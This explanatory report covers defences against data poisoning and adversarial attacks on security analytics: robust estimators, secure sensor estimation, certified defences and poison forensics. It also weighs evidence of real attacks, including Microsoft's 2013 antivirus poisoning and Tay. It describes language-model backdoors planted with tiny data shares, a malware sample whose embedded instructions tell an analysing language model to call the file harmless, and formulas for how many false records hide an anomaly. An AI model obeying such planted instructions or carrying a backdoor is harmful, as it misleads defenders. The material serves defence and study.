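A bank that cannot rule out a backdoor still has to decide on loans, and a company that suspects poisoned records still has to run its detector. Both need to know how far they can rely on what they have. A defender in this position may want to estimate four quantities:

| Quantity | Question for the company with the network detector |
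|---|---|
| True value | How much data do the machines really send on a normal day? |
| Contamination fraction | What share of the records did the adversary supply? |
| Required effort | How many false records would it take to hide a 40-megabyte transfer? |
| Damage done | Which past transfers did the detector wrongly accept? |

Answering one of these questions rarely answers the others. For example, a defender can often estimate the true value quite well without knowing which records are false.

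### Averages that survive bad data

Suppose a meter gives eleven readings: 9.7, 9.8, 9.8, 9.9, 9.9, 10.0, 10.1, 10.1, 10.2, 10.2 and 10.3. The mean and the median are both 10.0. If an adversary replaces the two lowest readings with 1,000, the mean rises to 190, while the median rises only to 10.1.

The *breakdown point* of an estimator is the share of bad data beyond which an adversary can set the result to any value. It is zero for the mean, because one extreme reading is enough, and 50% for the median. With five false readings out of eleven, the median cannot go above 10.3, the highest genuine reading, but with six the adversary can choose it freely. A mean that leaves out the two highest and two lowest readings can withstand two false readings but not three.

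Below the breakdown point, the adversary can still cause a smaller error. Suppose the amounts of data that machines send follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 40 megabytes. An adversary who supplies 5% of the records, all with very high values, raises the median by about 2.6 megabytes.

Collecting more data does not reduce this error. With a million records, chance would typically move the median by only 0.05 megabytes, but the 2.6-megabyte shift caused by the adversary would remain. Diakonikolas and Kane (2019), in *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics*, explain that every estimator has this limitation. Two slightly different sets of honest data can look identical once an adversary has added suitable false records to each, so no method can determine which set is real. A margin of error based only on the number of records is therefore too narrow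 if some of them may be false.

### Many features at once

Detectors often use hundreds of features, which makes taking the median of each one separately much less accurate, because small errors in the medians add up. Diakonikolas and Kane show that the total error can grow in proportion to ε√d, where ε is the fraction of the data that is contaminated and d is the number of features.

Removing outliers first does not solve the problem. Suppose each record has 400 independent features with a standard deviation of 1. Honest records are typically about √400 = 20 units from the true average, because small deviations in many features add up. An attacker can place false records at the same distance, all in the same direction. None of them is unusually far out, but if they make up 5% of the data, they move the average by one unit. With 10,000 features, the same share could move it by five units.

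Statisticians have long known an estimator that avoids this, the Tukey median, which takes every possible direction into account. But nobody knows a way to compute it that stays fast as the number of features grows. *Robust High-Dimensional Mean Estimation With Low Data Size, an Empirical Study* (2025) dates the breakthrough to around 2016, when two papers described methods that were both fast and accurate. One approach, called filtering, repeats three steps:

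1. Calculate the average of the records and find the direction in which they vary most.
2. If the variance in that direction is about what honest data would produce, accept the average.
3. Otherwise, remove records that lie unusually far out in that direction, or give them less weight, and start again.

Filtering works because false records cannot move the average far without increasing the variance. If a share ε of the records moves the average by δ, those records must be about δ/ε away in that direction, which adds about δ²/ε to the variance. In the example with 400 features, the false records add about 20 to a variance that should be 1. A shift of a tenth of a unit would do less harm, but it would be harder to notice because it would add only 0.2.

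The traffic detector that Rubinstein and colleagues poisoned did the opposite and treated large variation as normal. A defender can treat large variation as suspicious only if they know how much honest data should vary. How small an error the best methods can guarantee depends on this knowledge. The last column leaves out constant factors and measures the error in standard deviations:

| What the defender knows about honest data | Error grows in proportion to | Value at 5% contamination |
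|---|---|---|
| Normal distribution with known variance, and unlimited computing time | ε | 0.05 |
| Known variance and few extreme values | ε√ln(1/ε) | 0.09 |
| Only an upper limit on the variance | √ε | 0.22 |

None of these errors grows with the number of features, although the number of records needed does. The guarantees also hold even if an adversary inspects all the data and then replaces any records up to the share ε.

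Estimating the true average requires some assumption about the honest data. If 1% of a company's machines run the backups and send most of its traffic, an adversary who can replace 1% of the records can remove those machines from the data, and no estimator could then recover the true average.

The first of the new methods needed too much data and computing time for practical use. In *Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical* (2017), Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues reduced both and reported state-of-the-art results on synthetic and real data.

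Filtering does not show how many records are false. It can miss false records that lie in random directions, because their effects largely cancel out, and it removes some genuine records along with the harmful ones.

### The share of false records

A defender can try to estimate the contamination fraction from a screen's alarms. Suppose the screen flags a share p of all records, a share f of honest ones and a share s of false ones. The contamination fraction is then

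c = (p − f)/(s − f)

Suppose a screen for false records flags 3% of the live data and 1% of a trusted clean sample. If the screen catches 90% of false records, then 2.2% of the live data are false, but if it catches only 10%, then 22% are. The defender rarely knows what share the screen catches, because that depends on how the adversary made the records. Since no screen can catch more than 100% of false records, the defender can conclude that at least 2% of the live data are false, but cannot set a useful upper limit this way.

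Checking a random sample by hand can put an upper limit on the share of false data, as long as the checkers can recognise a false record. If 300 sampled records all prove genuine, the defender can be 95% confident that less than 1% of the data are false. But some attacks can succeed with a much smaller share. In an experiment by Anthropic and its partners, 0.00016% of the data was enough to plant a backdoor, and ruling out a share that small would take about 1.9 million checks.

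### Five sensors and the majority limit

Sensors offer another way to recover a true value, because several of them may measure the same thing. Suppose five sensors, A to E, measure the temperature of a tank, and an adversary makes the compromised ones agree on a false value:

| True temperature | Compromised sensors | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70° | D and E | 70° | 70° | 70° | 90° | 90° |
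| 70° | C, D and E | 70° | 70° | 90° | 90° | 90° |
| 90° | A and B | 70° | 70° | 90° | 90° | 90° |

When only D and E are compromised, the majority gives the right answer. When C is compromised too, the readings are the same as if the tank were at 90° and A and B were compromised, so no calculation based on the readings alone can distinguish the two cases. To withstand q compromised sensors, the defender needs more than 2q sensors in total, or outside knowledge, such as proof that nobody has tampered with A.

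In most plants, the sensors measure different but related things. Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2012), in *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks*, found the corresponding condition for systems that change over time. They describe the system's state at time t by a list of n numbers, x(t). A known matrix A determines how the state changes, another matrix C gives the honest readings, and the adversary can add any amount e(t) to the readings of the compromised sensors:

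x(t+1) = Ax(t), y(t) = Cx(t) + e(t)

The defender can always recover the state from T rounds of readings, despite q compromised sensors, if and only if

|supp(Cz) ∪ supp(CAz) ∪ … ∪ supp(CAᵀ⁻¹z)| > 2q for every z ≠ 0

Here z is the difference between two possible starting states, and "supp" is the set of sensors whose readings would differ between them. Any two states must produce different readings on more than 2q sensors. If the readings differ on only 2q sensors, the adversary can falsify q of them to match the wrong state while the other q match the true one, and the defender cannot tell which state is the true one.

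The number of compromised sensors a defender can tolerate therefore depends on how many sensors respond to a particular change, rather than how many the plant has. If only two of a plant's 50 sensors respond to the level of a tank, one compromised sensor is enough to make the level uncertain. The condition also shows that an adversary needs to compromise fewer sensors to confuse a defender than to deceive one. In the larger grid that Liu and colleagues simulated, an adversary usually needed to compromise ten meters to shift the estimate of one quantity without detection. If the adversary falsified only five of those ten, the operator would see that the readings conflicted but couldn't tell from them which five were genuine.

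Repeated readings can help. Suppose three sensors each measure a vehicle's position but not its speed. The defender can't determine the speed from a single round of readings, even if no sensor is compromised. After two rounds, a difference in speed shows up as a difference in position on all three sensors, so the defender can recover both position and speed even if one sensor is compromised.

Fawzi and colleagues proved that no system can withstand the compromise of half or more of its sensors. Almost all systems can withstand the highest number below half, such as two out of five, within n rounds, and waiting longer never helps. But "almost all" refers to matrices with arbitrary entries, whereas in real plants many entries are zero because each sensor responds to only part of the system.

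Working out how many compromised sensors a particular plant can withstand may require checking every subset of its sensors, and 40 sensors have more than a trillion subsets. Finding the smallest set of compromised sensors that would explain the readings is also too slow in general. Fawzi and colleagues therefore proposed minimising the total size of the discrepancies instead of the number of sensors. This method is fast, but it may withstand fewer compromised sensors.

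The defender can sometimes make a plant more resilient by changing how its local controller responds. Fawzi and colleagues showed that, for a broad class of plants, this can maximize the number of compromised sensors the defender can tolerate while leaving engineers almost free to choose how quickly the plant settles. The method only works if the local controller gets readings that the adversary cannot alter, for instance over a protected cable, but the central monitoring system can use more exposed connections.

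These results assume that readings from uncompromised sensors contain no noise, that the defender knows A and C exactly, and that the set of compromised sensors stays the same throughout the calculation. Noise would let a compromised sensor distort the estimate slightly without being detected.

### Deciding and estimating together

When readings are noisy, the defender cannot be sure which ones to trust. A common approach is to test for an attack, discard whatever looks compromised and calculate an estimate from the rest. This treats the test result as certain. If there is a 60% chance that a sensor is compromised, a defender who discards it has a 40% chance of throwing away good data.

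Sihag and Tajer (2018), in *Secure Estimation under Causative Attacks*, worked out how to make the decision and the estimate together. In their attacks, the adversary misleads the defender about how the readings relate to the quantity of interest, for instance by corrupting the historical data from which the defender learned that relationship. The defender has to decide whether this has happened and which sensors it affects, and then uses a different formula for the estimate in each case. Two numbers describe the result:

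- β is the highest acceptable probability of missing an attack or blaming the wrong sensors.
- q is the cost of errors in the estimate, such as the average squared error, divided by the lowest cost possible if no attack could occur. A value of 1.1 means that the cost is 10% higher.

The defender can also limit α, the probability of a false alarm. One of the paper's examples has two identical sensors whose ordinary noise has a standard deviation of 1. An attack on a sensor adds an error of up to 10 units in either direction. The table compares the best possible method with a simpler one designed for large systems:

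| False alarms (α) | Attacks missed or misidentified (β) | q, best method | q, simpler method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2% | 51% | 1.126 | 1.480 |
| 2.2% | 65% | 1.046 | 1.456 |
| 7.6% | 42% | 1.151 | 1.491 |

In the first two rows, tolerating more wrong decisions about attacks seems to improve the estimate. This is partly because of how Sihag and Tajer define q. For each possible situation, they average the cost only over cases in which the defender identified that situation correctly. A looser limit on wrong decisions lets the defender keep some of the hardest cases out of that average. The harm from relying on a compromised sensor after missing an attack does not count towards q. When the defender may misjudge 65% of attacks, a q of 1.046 is therefore much less reassuring than it looks.

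The best method quickly becomes impractical as the number of sensors grows. With 20 sensors, of which up to five may be compromised, the defender would have to consider 21,699 different attacks. With the simpler method, the defender decides in stages whether there is an attack, where it is and which sensors' estimates are reliable enough to combine. Both methods require the defender to know how likely each attack is and how it would change the data, which is hard to know about an unfamiliar adversary.

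### How many false records an attack would need

A defender may want to know before an attack how much effort it would take to defeat a detector. *Adversarial Anomaly Detection* (Bhargava, 2019), a doctoral dissertation at Purdue University, estimates this for an adversary who cannot change the record they want to hide, such as a large purchase with a stolen card. The adversary instead adds false records until the purchase looks normal. The estimate uses the general pattern of the data and of past attacks, and does not require knowledge of the specific attack to come.

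One of the three detectors Bhargava studied, DBSCAN, looks for dense clusters of records and treats anything outside them as an anomaly. To hide a record, the adversary has to extend a cluster until it reaches that record. If a cluster must have at least k records within a radius r, and the record lies at a distance D from the nearest cluster, this takes about

N = k × D/(2r)

false records, with D/(2r) rounded up. For example, if k is 30, r is 0.4 and D is 1.6, the adversary needs 60. Honest records that already lie in the gap reduce this number, so Bhargava estimated how many there would be by assuming that distances from the centre of the cluster follow a normal distribution.

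The local outlier factor (LOF) compares how crowded a record's surroundings are with those of its neighbours, and the one-class support vector machine (SVM) draws a boundary around most of the data. Bhargava tested all three detectors on samples of 700 normal records from five public datasets. Two of the datasets cover network traffic, and the others cover credit card payments, thyroid disease and measurements from Yahoo's services. For each kind of attack, he averaged the results over ten examples.

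| Detector | Average share of the training data the adversary needed |
|---|---|
| DBSCAN | About 6% |
| LOF | About 1.4% |
| One-class SVM, adversary with full knowledge | 0.76% |
| One-class SVM, simpler method of attack | 1.22% |

Bhargava compared the predicted and actual numbers in charts and described them as comparable. That is a loose standard, so a defender should treat such a prediction as a rough guide. An anomaly very close to the SVM's boundary may also need fewer false records than the average, perhaps only one, so a company cannot assume it is safe just because an adversary controls less than 0.76% of its data.

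For the SVM, Bhargava also derived an upper limit on the number of false records the adversary needs, as a share of the training data. The limit is ν, the largest share of training records that the defender allows to fall outside the boundary. With 700 records and ν at 1% or 2%, as in the main tests with curved boundaries, the limit is 7 or 14. The adversary actually needed an average of four with full knowledge and about six with the simpler method. Raising ν makes the attack harder but also makes the detector reject more honest records.

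These attacks often reduced the detectors' false alarms, so a defender who judges a detector mainly by that measure might see the change as an improvement. As a cluster or boundary expanded to include the anomaly, it also took in legitimate records that had previously set off false alarms. In one test of DBSCAN, the false positive rate fell from 1.7% to 0.3%.

### Guarantees against every attack

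Bhargava's estimates apply to particular ways of attacking a detector, and a cleverer adversary might need fewer records. A *certified defence* comes with a proven limit on the harm that any attack using a given number of bad records can do.

One such defence divides the training data into separate parts, trains a model on each part and lets the models vote. A fixed rule assigns each record to a part according to its content, so adding one false record can affect only one model. Suppose 34 of 50 models classify an event as hostile and 16 as harmless. Eight false records could change at most eight votes, which would still leave a majority of 26 to 24. The defender can therefore be certain that adding eight records would not change the verdict, however the adversary designed them.

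Levine and Feizi tested this design in *Deep Partition Aggregation* (2020). On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits with 60,000 training images, they guaranteed the model's answer for at least half of the test images against more than 500 added images, about 0.8% of the training data. On CIFAR-10, a harder collection with 50,000 small colour photographs for training, the guarantee held against only nine added images, about 0.02%. In 2022, Wang, Levine and Feizi improved the design by letting the parts overlap in a controlled way. For a given number of bad images, this raised the share of test images with a guarantee by up to 3 percentage points on MNIST and 4 on CIFAR-10.

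The guarantee is weaker on hard problems because each model learns from only a small part of the data. This could be a serious disadvantage in security, where examples of attacks are scarce. A bank with 200 confirmed frauds would have only four for each of 50 models. The certificate also shows only that the attack will not change the verdict, which may already have been wrong.

Other certificates limit the damage to a model as a whole. Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, studied classifiers protected by a simple outlier screen. The classifiers were resilient on two image datasets, but on film reviews, 3% poisoned data could raise the error rate from 12% to 23%. How well this kind of defence works can therefore depend on the dataset.

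To use any of these certificates, the defender needs an upper limit on the number of bad records. The defender can sometimes get this limit by controlling who can add data, but cannot get it from alarm counts. For example, if each customer account can submit only one fraud report a month, an adversary with five accounts can add at most five reports a month.

### Tracing a failure and repairing the model

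After a detector misses an attack, the defender can look for the training records responsible. Suppose the defender has 64 weeks of training data and suspects that one week contains poison. It can retrain the detector without half of the weeks and check whether the detector now catches the attack. If so, the poisoned week was in the half left out. Repeating this on the suspect half each time would identify the week after six rounds of retraining.

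This search fails if the adversary spread the poison out or added more than necessary. If 250 documents are enough for a backdoor, an adversary who planted 500, split evenly between the two halves of the data, would still have a working backdoor after the defender removed either half.

In *Poison Forensics* (2022), Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues used a more flexible search. Starting from an input that the model had misclassified, they repeatedly sorted the training records into groups and set aside those that had not contributed to the error. Across six types of poisoning attack on image and malware classifiers, more than 98% of the records they identified were poisoned, and they found more than 96% of all the poisoned records. The method needs a known failure, so it cannot find poison that has not yet caused one. It also needs the original training data, which a company that bought its model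 may not have.

The most reliable repair is to discard the model and train a new one on a clean copy of the data. The defender must know when the poisoning began, and it loses any legitimate data collected since then that it can't separate from the poisoned data. If the defender started from a published language model, it also needs a clean copy of that model, because a backdoor in it may remain after retraining on clean data.

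Retraining also helps measure the damage already done. The company can run its stored records through both detectors and examine the events that the old one accepted and the new one flags. Some of these differences will be unrelated to the attack, because two detectors trained on clean data rarely agree on everything. Suppose the old and new detectors disagree on 1,400 past events, while two clean ones typically disagree on 900. The excess of about 500 is a rough measure of how many judgements the poisoning changed. Analysts would still have to investigate the events to find out which were hostile, and the comparison cannot recover events that the adversary kept out of the records.

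Retraining a large model can be so expensive that defenders look for shortcuts. One is *approximate unlearning*, which adjusts a finished model to make it behave as if it had never seen certain records. Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues tested several such methods on image classifiers and language models in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* (2024). In both kinds of model, the methods failed to remove the effects of several types of poisoning, even with a relatively large computing budget. A defender who uses one of them should therefore check whether the original failure still occurs, but passing this check does not prove the poison is gone.

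Dividing the training data into parts reduces the computation needed for an exact repair. If each record influenced only one of 50 models, the defender can remove a false record's influence completely by retraining that model on the rest of its 2% of the data. The more parts the false records reached, the more models the defender has to retrain, up to all 50.

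## Whether attackers do this in practice

A security team with a limited budget has to decide whether to prepare for these attacks or for more ordinary ones. The argument for putting these attacks first depends on four claims: adversaries have a motive to attack analytics, they can reach the data, the methods work outside the laboratory, and easier methods would not serve them as well. There is good evidence for the first two. The evidence on how well the methods work outside the laboratory is mixed, and easier methods would often serve adversaries at least as well.

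The Duqu 2.0, Midnight Blizzard and Stuxnet intruders wanted to learn what defenders knew or to hide sabotage from them, which suggests a motive for attacking defenders' analytics. These intruders had broken into their victims' systems, but a case from 2013 shows what someone could do from outside.

### Attacks on shared malware collections

On 7 March 2013, Microsoft's antivirus software began to identify a Brother printer installer, an Epson service and a file utility as malware, though all three were harmless. Jia and Batchelder (2013) report in *Working together to defeat attacks against AV automation* that the mistake affected hundreds of thousands of customers and that Microsoft corrected it within eight hours. They found that someone had fed the company's automated systems hundreds of crafted files the day before. The files were harmless but contained fragments of antivirus companies'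 own detection patterns, which caused the systems to classify clean code as malware.

Batchelder and Jia (2013) explain in *Immunity from antimalware automation attacks* that the files reached Microsoft through VirusTotal, a service that scans uploaded files with many antivirus products and shares them with security companies. The attacker therefore did not have to enter Microsoft's network. The sender used Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. About 300 such files arrived between 6 March and 12 April. About 2,000 junk files followed from 29 April and nearly caused another false detection. Two crafted files also turned up in the August test set of AV-Test, a laboratory that compares antivirus products, so the attack had begun to contaminate data that the industry treats as ground truth.

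This is strong evidence that outsiders can poison a working security tool, but nobody learned who did it or why. Batchelder and Jia assumed the sender was looking for weaknesses, perhaps to make an antivirus product block a chosen victim's software later. They searched three months of records for such an attack and found six suspicious events but nothing conclusive. They also looked for faked telemetry among reports that reached Microsoft through Tor and found none.

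In December 2013, another crafted file raised the impact of incorrect detections to about one in 100,000, compared with one in a million in a normal month, according to Microsoft figures reposted by Secure Hunter (2014).

McAfee's researchers investigated another flood of files on a virus-sharing platform after an unusual rise in reports of one ransomware family. PromptRiskDB's *VirusTotal Poisoning* lists the case as a real incident by an unknown actor. According to AVID (2023), a database of AI vulnerabilities, someone had used software to generate variants of a single file, and some were classified as the same ransomware even though they could not run. A file that cannot run is useless for extortion, so its maker was probably more interested in the analysis systems than in victims. That person could have been a criminal, a researcher or a hobbyist.

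Malware authors also use public analysis services for probing. In 2015, Graziano and colleagues studied submissions to a service that runs suspicious files in a sealed environment and reports what they do. They found developers submitting their own unfinished programs to test them or to work on avoiding detection. Samples from some well-known espionage campaigns had been submitted months or years before anyone discovered the campaigns. The researchers had to infer who was a developer from the files and the pattern of submissions, and they could not observe developers who tested their work in private.

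### Real attacks and researchers' exercises

MITRE, which maintains the ATT&CK catalogue, also runs ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems. The ATLAS case studies are often cited as evidence that such attacks happen in practice. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense (2024) describes them as based on "real-world attacks or realistic red teaming exercises". Because testers play the attacker in red teaming exercises, the number of case studies is a poor measure of the number of real attacks.

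An early version of the collection, the *Case Studies Page*, listed 11 cases as evidence that attacks were appearing in the wild. Researchers or companies' own testers carried out most of them. One exception was Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from conversations on Twitter. Hershkovitz recounts that users fed it racist and inflammatory messages after its launch on 23 March 2016, and that it was repeating such material within 16 hours. Microsoft shut it down and blamed a coordinated attack. Tay was not a security tool, but the episode shows that people will poison a system that learns from strangers even when they have little to gain.

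In another exception, fraudsters in China used stolen photographs and deepfakes to get past the face recognition that a government tax office relied on to validate invoices. They obtained 77 million dollars, according to *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (Raff, Benaroch and Farris, 2025). By contrast, the people who evaded Cylance's antivirus software and Proofpoint's spam filter reported the weaknesses.

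| Case | Who did it | Status | Was the target a security or fraud control? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's antivirus systems, 2013 | Unknown | Real attack | Yes |
| Tay, 2016 | Twitter users | Real attack | No |
| Ransomware variants on VirusTotal | Unknown | Real incident, purpose unknown | Yes |
| Face recognition at a Chinese tax office | Fraudsters | Real attack | Yes |
| Cylance's antivirus software | Researchers | Exercise | Yes |
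| Proofpoint's spam filter | Researchers | Exercise | Yes |

Companies sometimes blur the distinction between attacks that are possible and attacks that have happened. In 2025, the security company Trend Micro announced an ATLAS case study based on what it called a real-world poisoning attack on a model in the cloud. Its figures come from its own research, which found more than 8,000 exposed registries of software packages and 1,453 AI models that an attacker could have exploited. About 70% of the registries let outsiders change their contents. This is good evidence that attackers could have reached many systems, but it does not show that any attacker used that access.

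MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026) rates each technique as feasible, demonstrated or realized. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) describes a new filter for these ratings, which makes it easier to separate realized techniques from the rest, and reports more than 20 new case studies. Some of that growth may reflect easier submission and monthly updates rather than more attacks.

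Recent malicious incidents have mostly involved the systems around a model. Liaghati's conference talk *MITRE ATLAS* (2025) gave examples of attacks on the systems that host AI. Vectra AI's *Data poisoning* reports that in May 2026 researchers found malware in the top trending model repository on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Such malware attacks the computers of people who download it and does not necessarily change what any model has learned.

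Text aimed at AI analysis tools has also appeared in malware. In June 2025, the security company Check Point described a sample that contained instructions for a language model to declare the file harmless. The instructions failed against the models Check Point tried, and the program looked unfinished, so it may have been an experiment. The sample shows that somebody has tried this in real malware, but not that it has helped an intruder.

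### How well the methods work outside the laboratory

Kegelmeyer's complaint about unrealistic adversaries concerned early research on evasion. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) found related problems in newer work. It reviewed all 88 papers on attacks against machine learning, or defences against them, that four leading security conferences published from 2019 to 2021. Of these, 63% used images, only 5% dealt with malware, phishing or intrusion detection, and only 20% included experiments on real systems.

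The *gradient* in their title measures how a model's output changes with each small change to its input. An attacker who knows the model can use the gradient to find the most effective changes. Outsiders rarely know the model, and many can't see its output. At Facebook, for example, a spammer has to get past four layers of defence, which check for automated activity, fake or stolen accounts, unusual behaviour and forbidden content. Spammers usually can't tell which layer blocked them, and the same post may get different responses at different times.

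This makes probing less efficient than many experiments suggest. *Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks*, a 2025 workshop paper, notes that earlier studies had reported success rates above 95% with fewer than 1,000 queries against image classifiers. The methods did less well when the researchers attacked commercial cloud services directly, and the researchers attributed the gap to common mistakes in the earlier experiments.

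Network intrusion detectors may be harder still to attack this way. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) points out that outsiders are not meant to query them and that the features of network traffic constrain one another. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) criticises earlier assessments for ignoring that modern models change over time. These changes can make a prepared evasion obsolete.

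None of this makes evasion impractical in general. In a 2021 competition that Apruzzese and colleagues analysed, contestants had to alter ten phishing pages to fool seven detectors without changing how the pages looked. Four teams succeeded with every page and every detector:

| Final rank | Queries |
|---|---|
| 1 | 320 |
| 2 | 343 |
| 3 | 608 |
| 4 | 9,982 |

The ranking rewarded teams for using few queries, but a criminal might care more about time. The third-placed entrant worked alone and finished on day 12, whereas the winning team of two submitted its last entry on day 42. Both entrants relied on their knowledge of web pages rather than on gradients. They had an advantage over most criminals, because they could see the exact probability that the detectors assigned to each page.

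*Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) suggests that an attacker could also try random changes and keep the best one at each step, instead of computing gradients. So a weakness that researchers found using gradients may still matter even if no real attacker computes them.

### Cheaper ways past a detector

In August 2022, Apruzzese and colleagues also looked for real-world attacks by searching a public database of more than 1,600 reports of AI failures. The term "evasion" returned two results and "adversarial machine learning" returned six.

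They then turned to 9,174 pages that a security company's phishing detector had marked as uncertain in July 2022. The pages imitated sites from the 40 domains that phishers targeted most. Two of the researchers went through about 4,600 of them until they had found 100 that could plausibly be deliberate evasions. Phishers had used simple tricks, such as changing the style of the company name (25 pages), blurring the logo (23) and cropping images (20), and some pages combined more than one. Criminals have used similar methods against text recognition software for decades.

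The team concluded that phishers had little reason to use anything more complicated. Apruzzese and colleagues argue that a real attacker will choose the working strategy that takes the fewest resources. They quote an online discussion in which Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, made a related point. He thinks that building a tool to produce varied attacks with no obvious feature in common takes far more resources than calculating the best way to fool a model.

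But a blurred logo is still a deceptive input, so the study is some of the best evidence that attackers routinely try to mislead analytics, even though it undermines the claim that they need advanced methods. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* similarly argues that the most practical attacks on network detectors are simple changes that require no knowledge of the model. A defender who prepares only for sophisticated attacks may therefore miss the common ones.

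Attackers also have easier methods than poisoning. Raff and colleagues note that someone who wants a false cancer diagnosis could alter the patient's medical record, which would take less effort than forging a scan as in the CT-GAN experiment. They rate poisoning as unrealistic or impractical for the average company, and evasion as realistic for an attacker with limited knowledge. They state that these ratings are their own judgement. Their review of eight cases, drawn mainly from ATLAS, included no poisoning by an attacker with little or partial knowledge. However, they excluded cases that relied on human effort alone, such as Tay, and the eight did not include Microsoft's 2013 case.

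They also calculated when it makes sense to replace an ordinary model with one that is harder to fool but less accurate. Let A be the ordinary model's accuracy, p the share of inputs that are attacks, and z the accuracy lost by switching. If every attack fools the ordinary model and all errors cost the same, switching pays only if

z < pA

With 95% accuracy and attacks making up 1% of inputs, the defender can accept losing up to 0.95 percentage points of accuracy. The extra cost of training the hardened model lowers this limit. The limit also depends heavily on the assumption that a successful attack does as much harm as an ordinary error. If it does 100 times as much, almost the same loss of accuracy is acceptable when only one input in 10,000 is an attack.

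Raff and colleagues accept that costs can differ this much, and they make exceptions for governments, banks and companies whose models go into other companies' products. These include many of the defenders who depend most on analytics. Simpler methods also don't work for some attackers. Stuxnet's operators couldn't just switch off the sensors, because the plant's staff had to see normal readings for the sabotage to continue.

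### The Israeli memorandum's four cases

In an April 2026 memorandum for Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, Hershkovitz reached a more alarming conclusion, calling poisoning "a practical method" and no longer hypothetical. Hershkovitz presents four cases as real-world examples but describes two of them as demonstrations by researchers.

Researchers from Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich showed that an attacker could take control of 0.01% of a large training dataset for about $60. They also estimated that well-timed edits could poison at least 6.5% of the English Wikipedia documents in a training set. PromptRiskDB's *Web-Scale Data Poisoning* lists the dataset attack as an exercise, but it is still strong evidence of how much training data an attacker could reach. The 0.01% share is about 60 times the share that planted a backdoor in the largest language model Anthropic and its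 partners tested.

The other demonstration used a model that predicts doses of warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. Poisoned training data changed the recommended dose for 75% of patients by an average of 93%. This was a controlled study on an existing dataset, so it shows how severe the damage could be but not whether anyone would attempt such an attack.

Tay was a real attack, and so is the fourth case, the Pravda network of pro-Russian websites. Investigators found more than 1,900 links to the network across 44 language editions of Wikipedia, which is convincing evidence of an organised effort to place false material where AI developers collect data. The effect on the models is less certain. Hershkovitz states that the operation successfully poisons training data and that chatbots gave no warnings about the network's content, but a chatbot that repeats a false report may have just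 found it through a web search rather than learned it in training. According to the memorandum's more careful summary, the material may later enter training data.

None of the four cases involved an adversary poisoning a detector. Together they suggest that poisoning is feasible and sometimes cheap, and that at least one state-linked network is filling public sources with false material, but they do not show that poisoning is common. Hershkovitz writes that investigators have traced several recent incidents to contractors and companies aligned with states, but does not name the incidents there. For this claim, Hershkovitz cites mainly surveys and technical studies, along with a law journal article.

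Earlier claims that poisoning was already happening also rest on few cases. In 2018, Paudice and colleagues cited the 2013 Microsoft slides and two magazine articles.

### What practitioners report

Surveys are better evidence of what security staff worry about than of what has happened to them. In 2020, Kumar and colleagues questioned 28 companies. Poisoning was their main worry, but most did not know how to respond to attacks on machine learning, and only six were ready to assign staff to building more robust models. In 2022, Grosse and colleagues surveyed 139 practitioners about such attacks. Apruzzese and colleagues use the quotation "Why do so?" to summarise the general attitude to countermeasures.

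In 2020, the research company Gartner predicted that 30% of cyberattacks would involve poisoning, model theft or deceptive inputs by 2022. In the Sandia position paper *Counter-Adversarial Machine Learning is a Critical Concern*, Wendt (2022) found little evidence of open attacks but expected them to become common soon. Nothing in the public record since then comes close to Gartner's figure. Wendt's forecast is harder to judge, because attacks on AI systems have become more varied while documented poisoning of detectors remains rare.

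In a 2025 survey by IO, a British compliance company, about a quarter of roughly 3,000 security managers in Britain and the United States said their organisations had suffered data poisoning in the past year. This is hard to reconcile with the small number of documented cases. Respondents may have counted any bad data or suspicious file as poisoning, and few organisations have the tools to confirm it. Vectra AI reported in 2026 that none of the analyst or survey sources it checked gave a figure for how often poisoning occurs.

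### Rare or unnoticed

Successful poisoning may go unrecorded because nobody notices it. The phishing study has a similar gap, since it examined only pages that the detector found uncertain and would have missed any page that fooled the detector completely. Apruzzese and colleagues concede that real attackers may compute gradients without anyone being able to prove it. Even when investigators have the page, they can rarely tell whether the attacker calculated a change or guessed it.

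Poisoning that causes false alarms is hard to miss, as Microsoft learned when its customers' printer software stopped being trusted. If such attacks were common against widely used products, more of them should have been reported. But poisoning that makes a detector ignore one intruder produces no complaints, so the lack of reported cases is much weaker evidence that it is rare.

How much a defender learns from finding nothing depends on how good the search was. Suppose a company thinks there is a 10% chance that someone has poisoned its detector. If its checks would catch poisoning 90% of the time and find nothing, the chance falls to about 1%. If the checks would catch it only 10% of the time, the chance falls to about 9%.

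The company can estimate that catch rate by having a separate team plant poisoned records in a copy of its system and counting how many the analysts find. The planted records have to resemble what a capable adversary would use, or the estimate will be too high. If several companies ran such tests and found no real poisoning, that would be evidence that poisoning is rare, but it would mean little if their analysts had missed most of the planted records.

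As another check, Raff and colleagues recommend having experts re-examine a random sample of a model's decisions. As with hand checks of training data, a clean sample can rule out widespread evasion, but it can't rule out a small number of hostile events among many harmless ones.

Evidence from the attackers' side, such as seized computers, leaked messages and court testimony, would help most with the rare, targeted cases. It could show whether intruders had studied a detector or prepared poisoned data, even where the victim noticed nothing.
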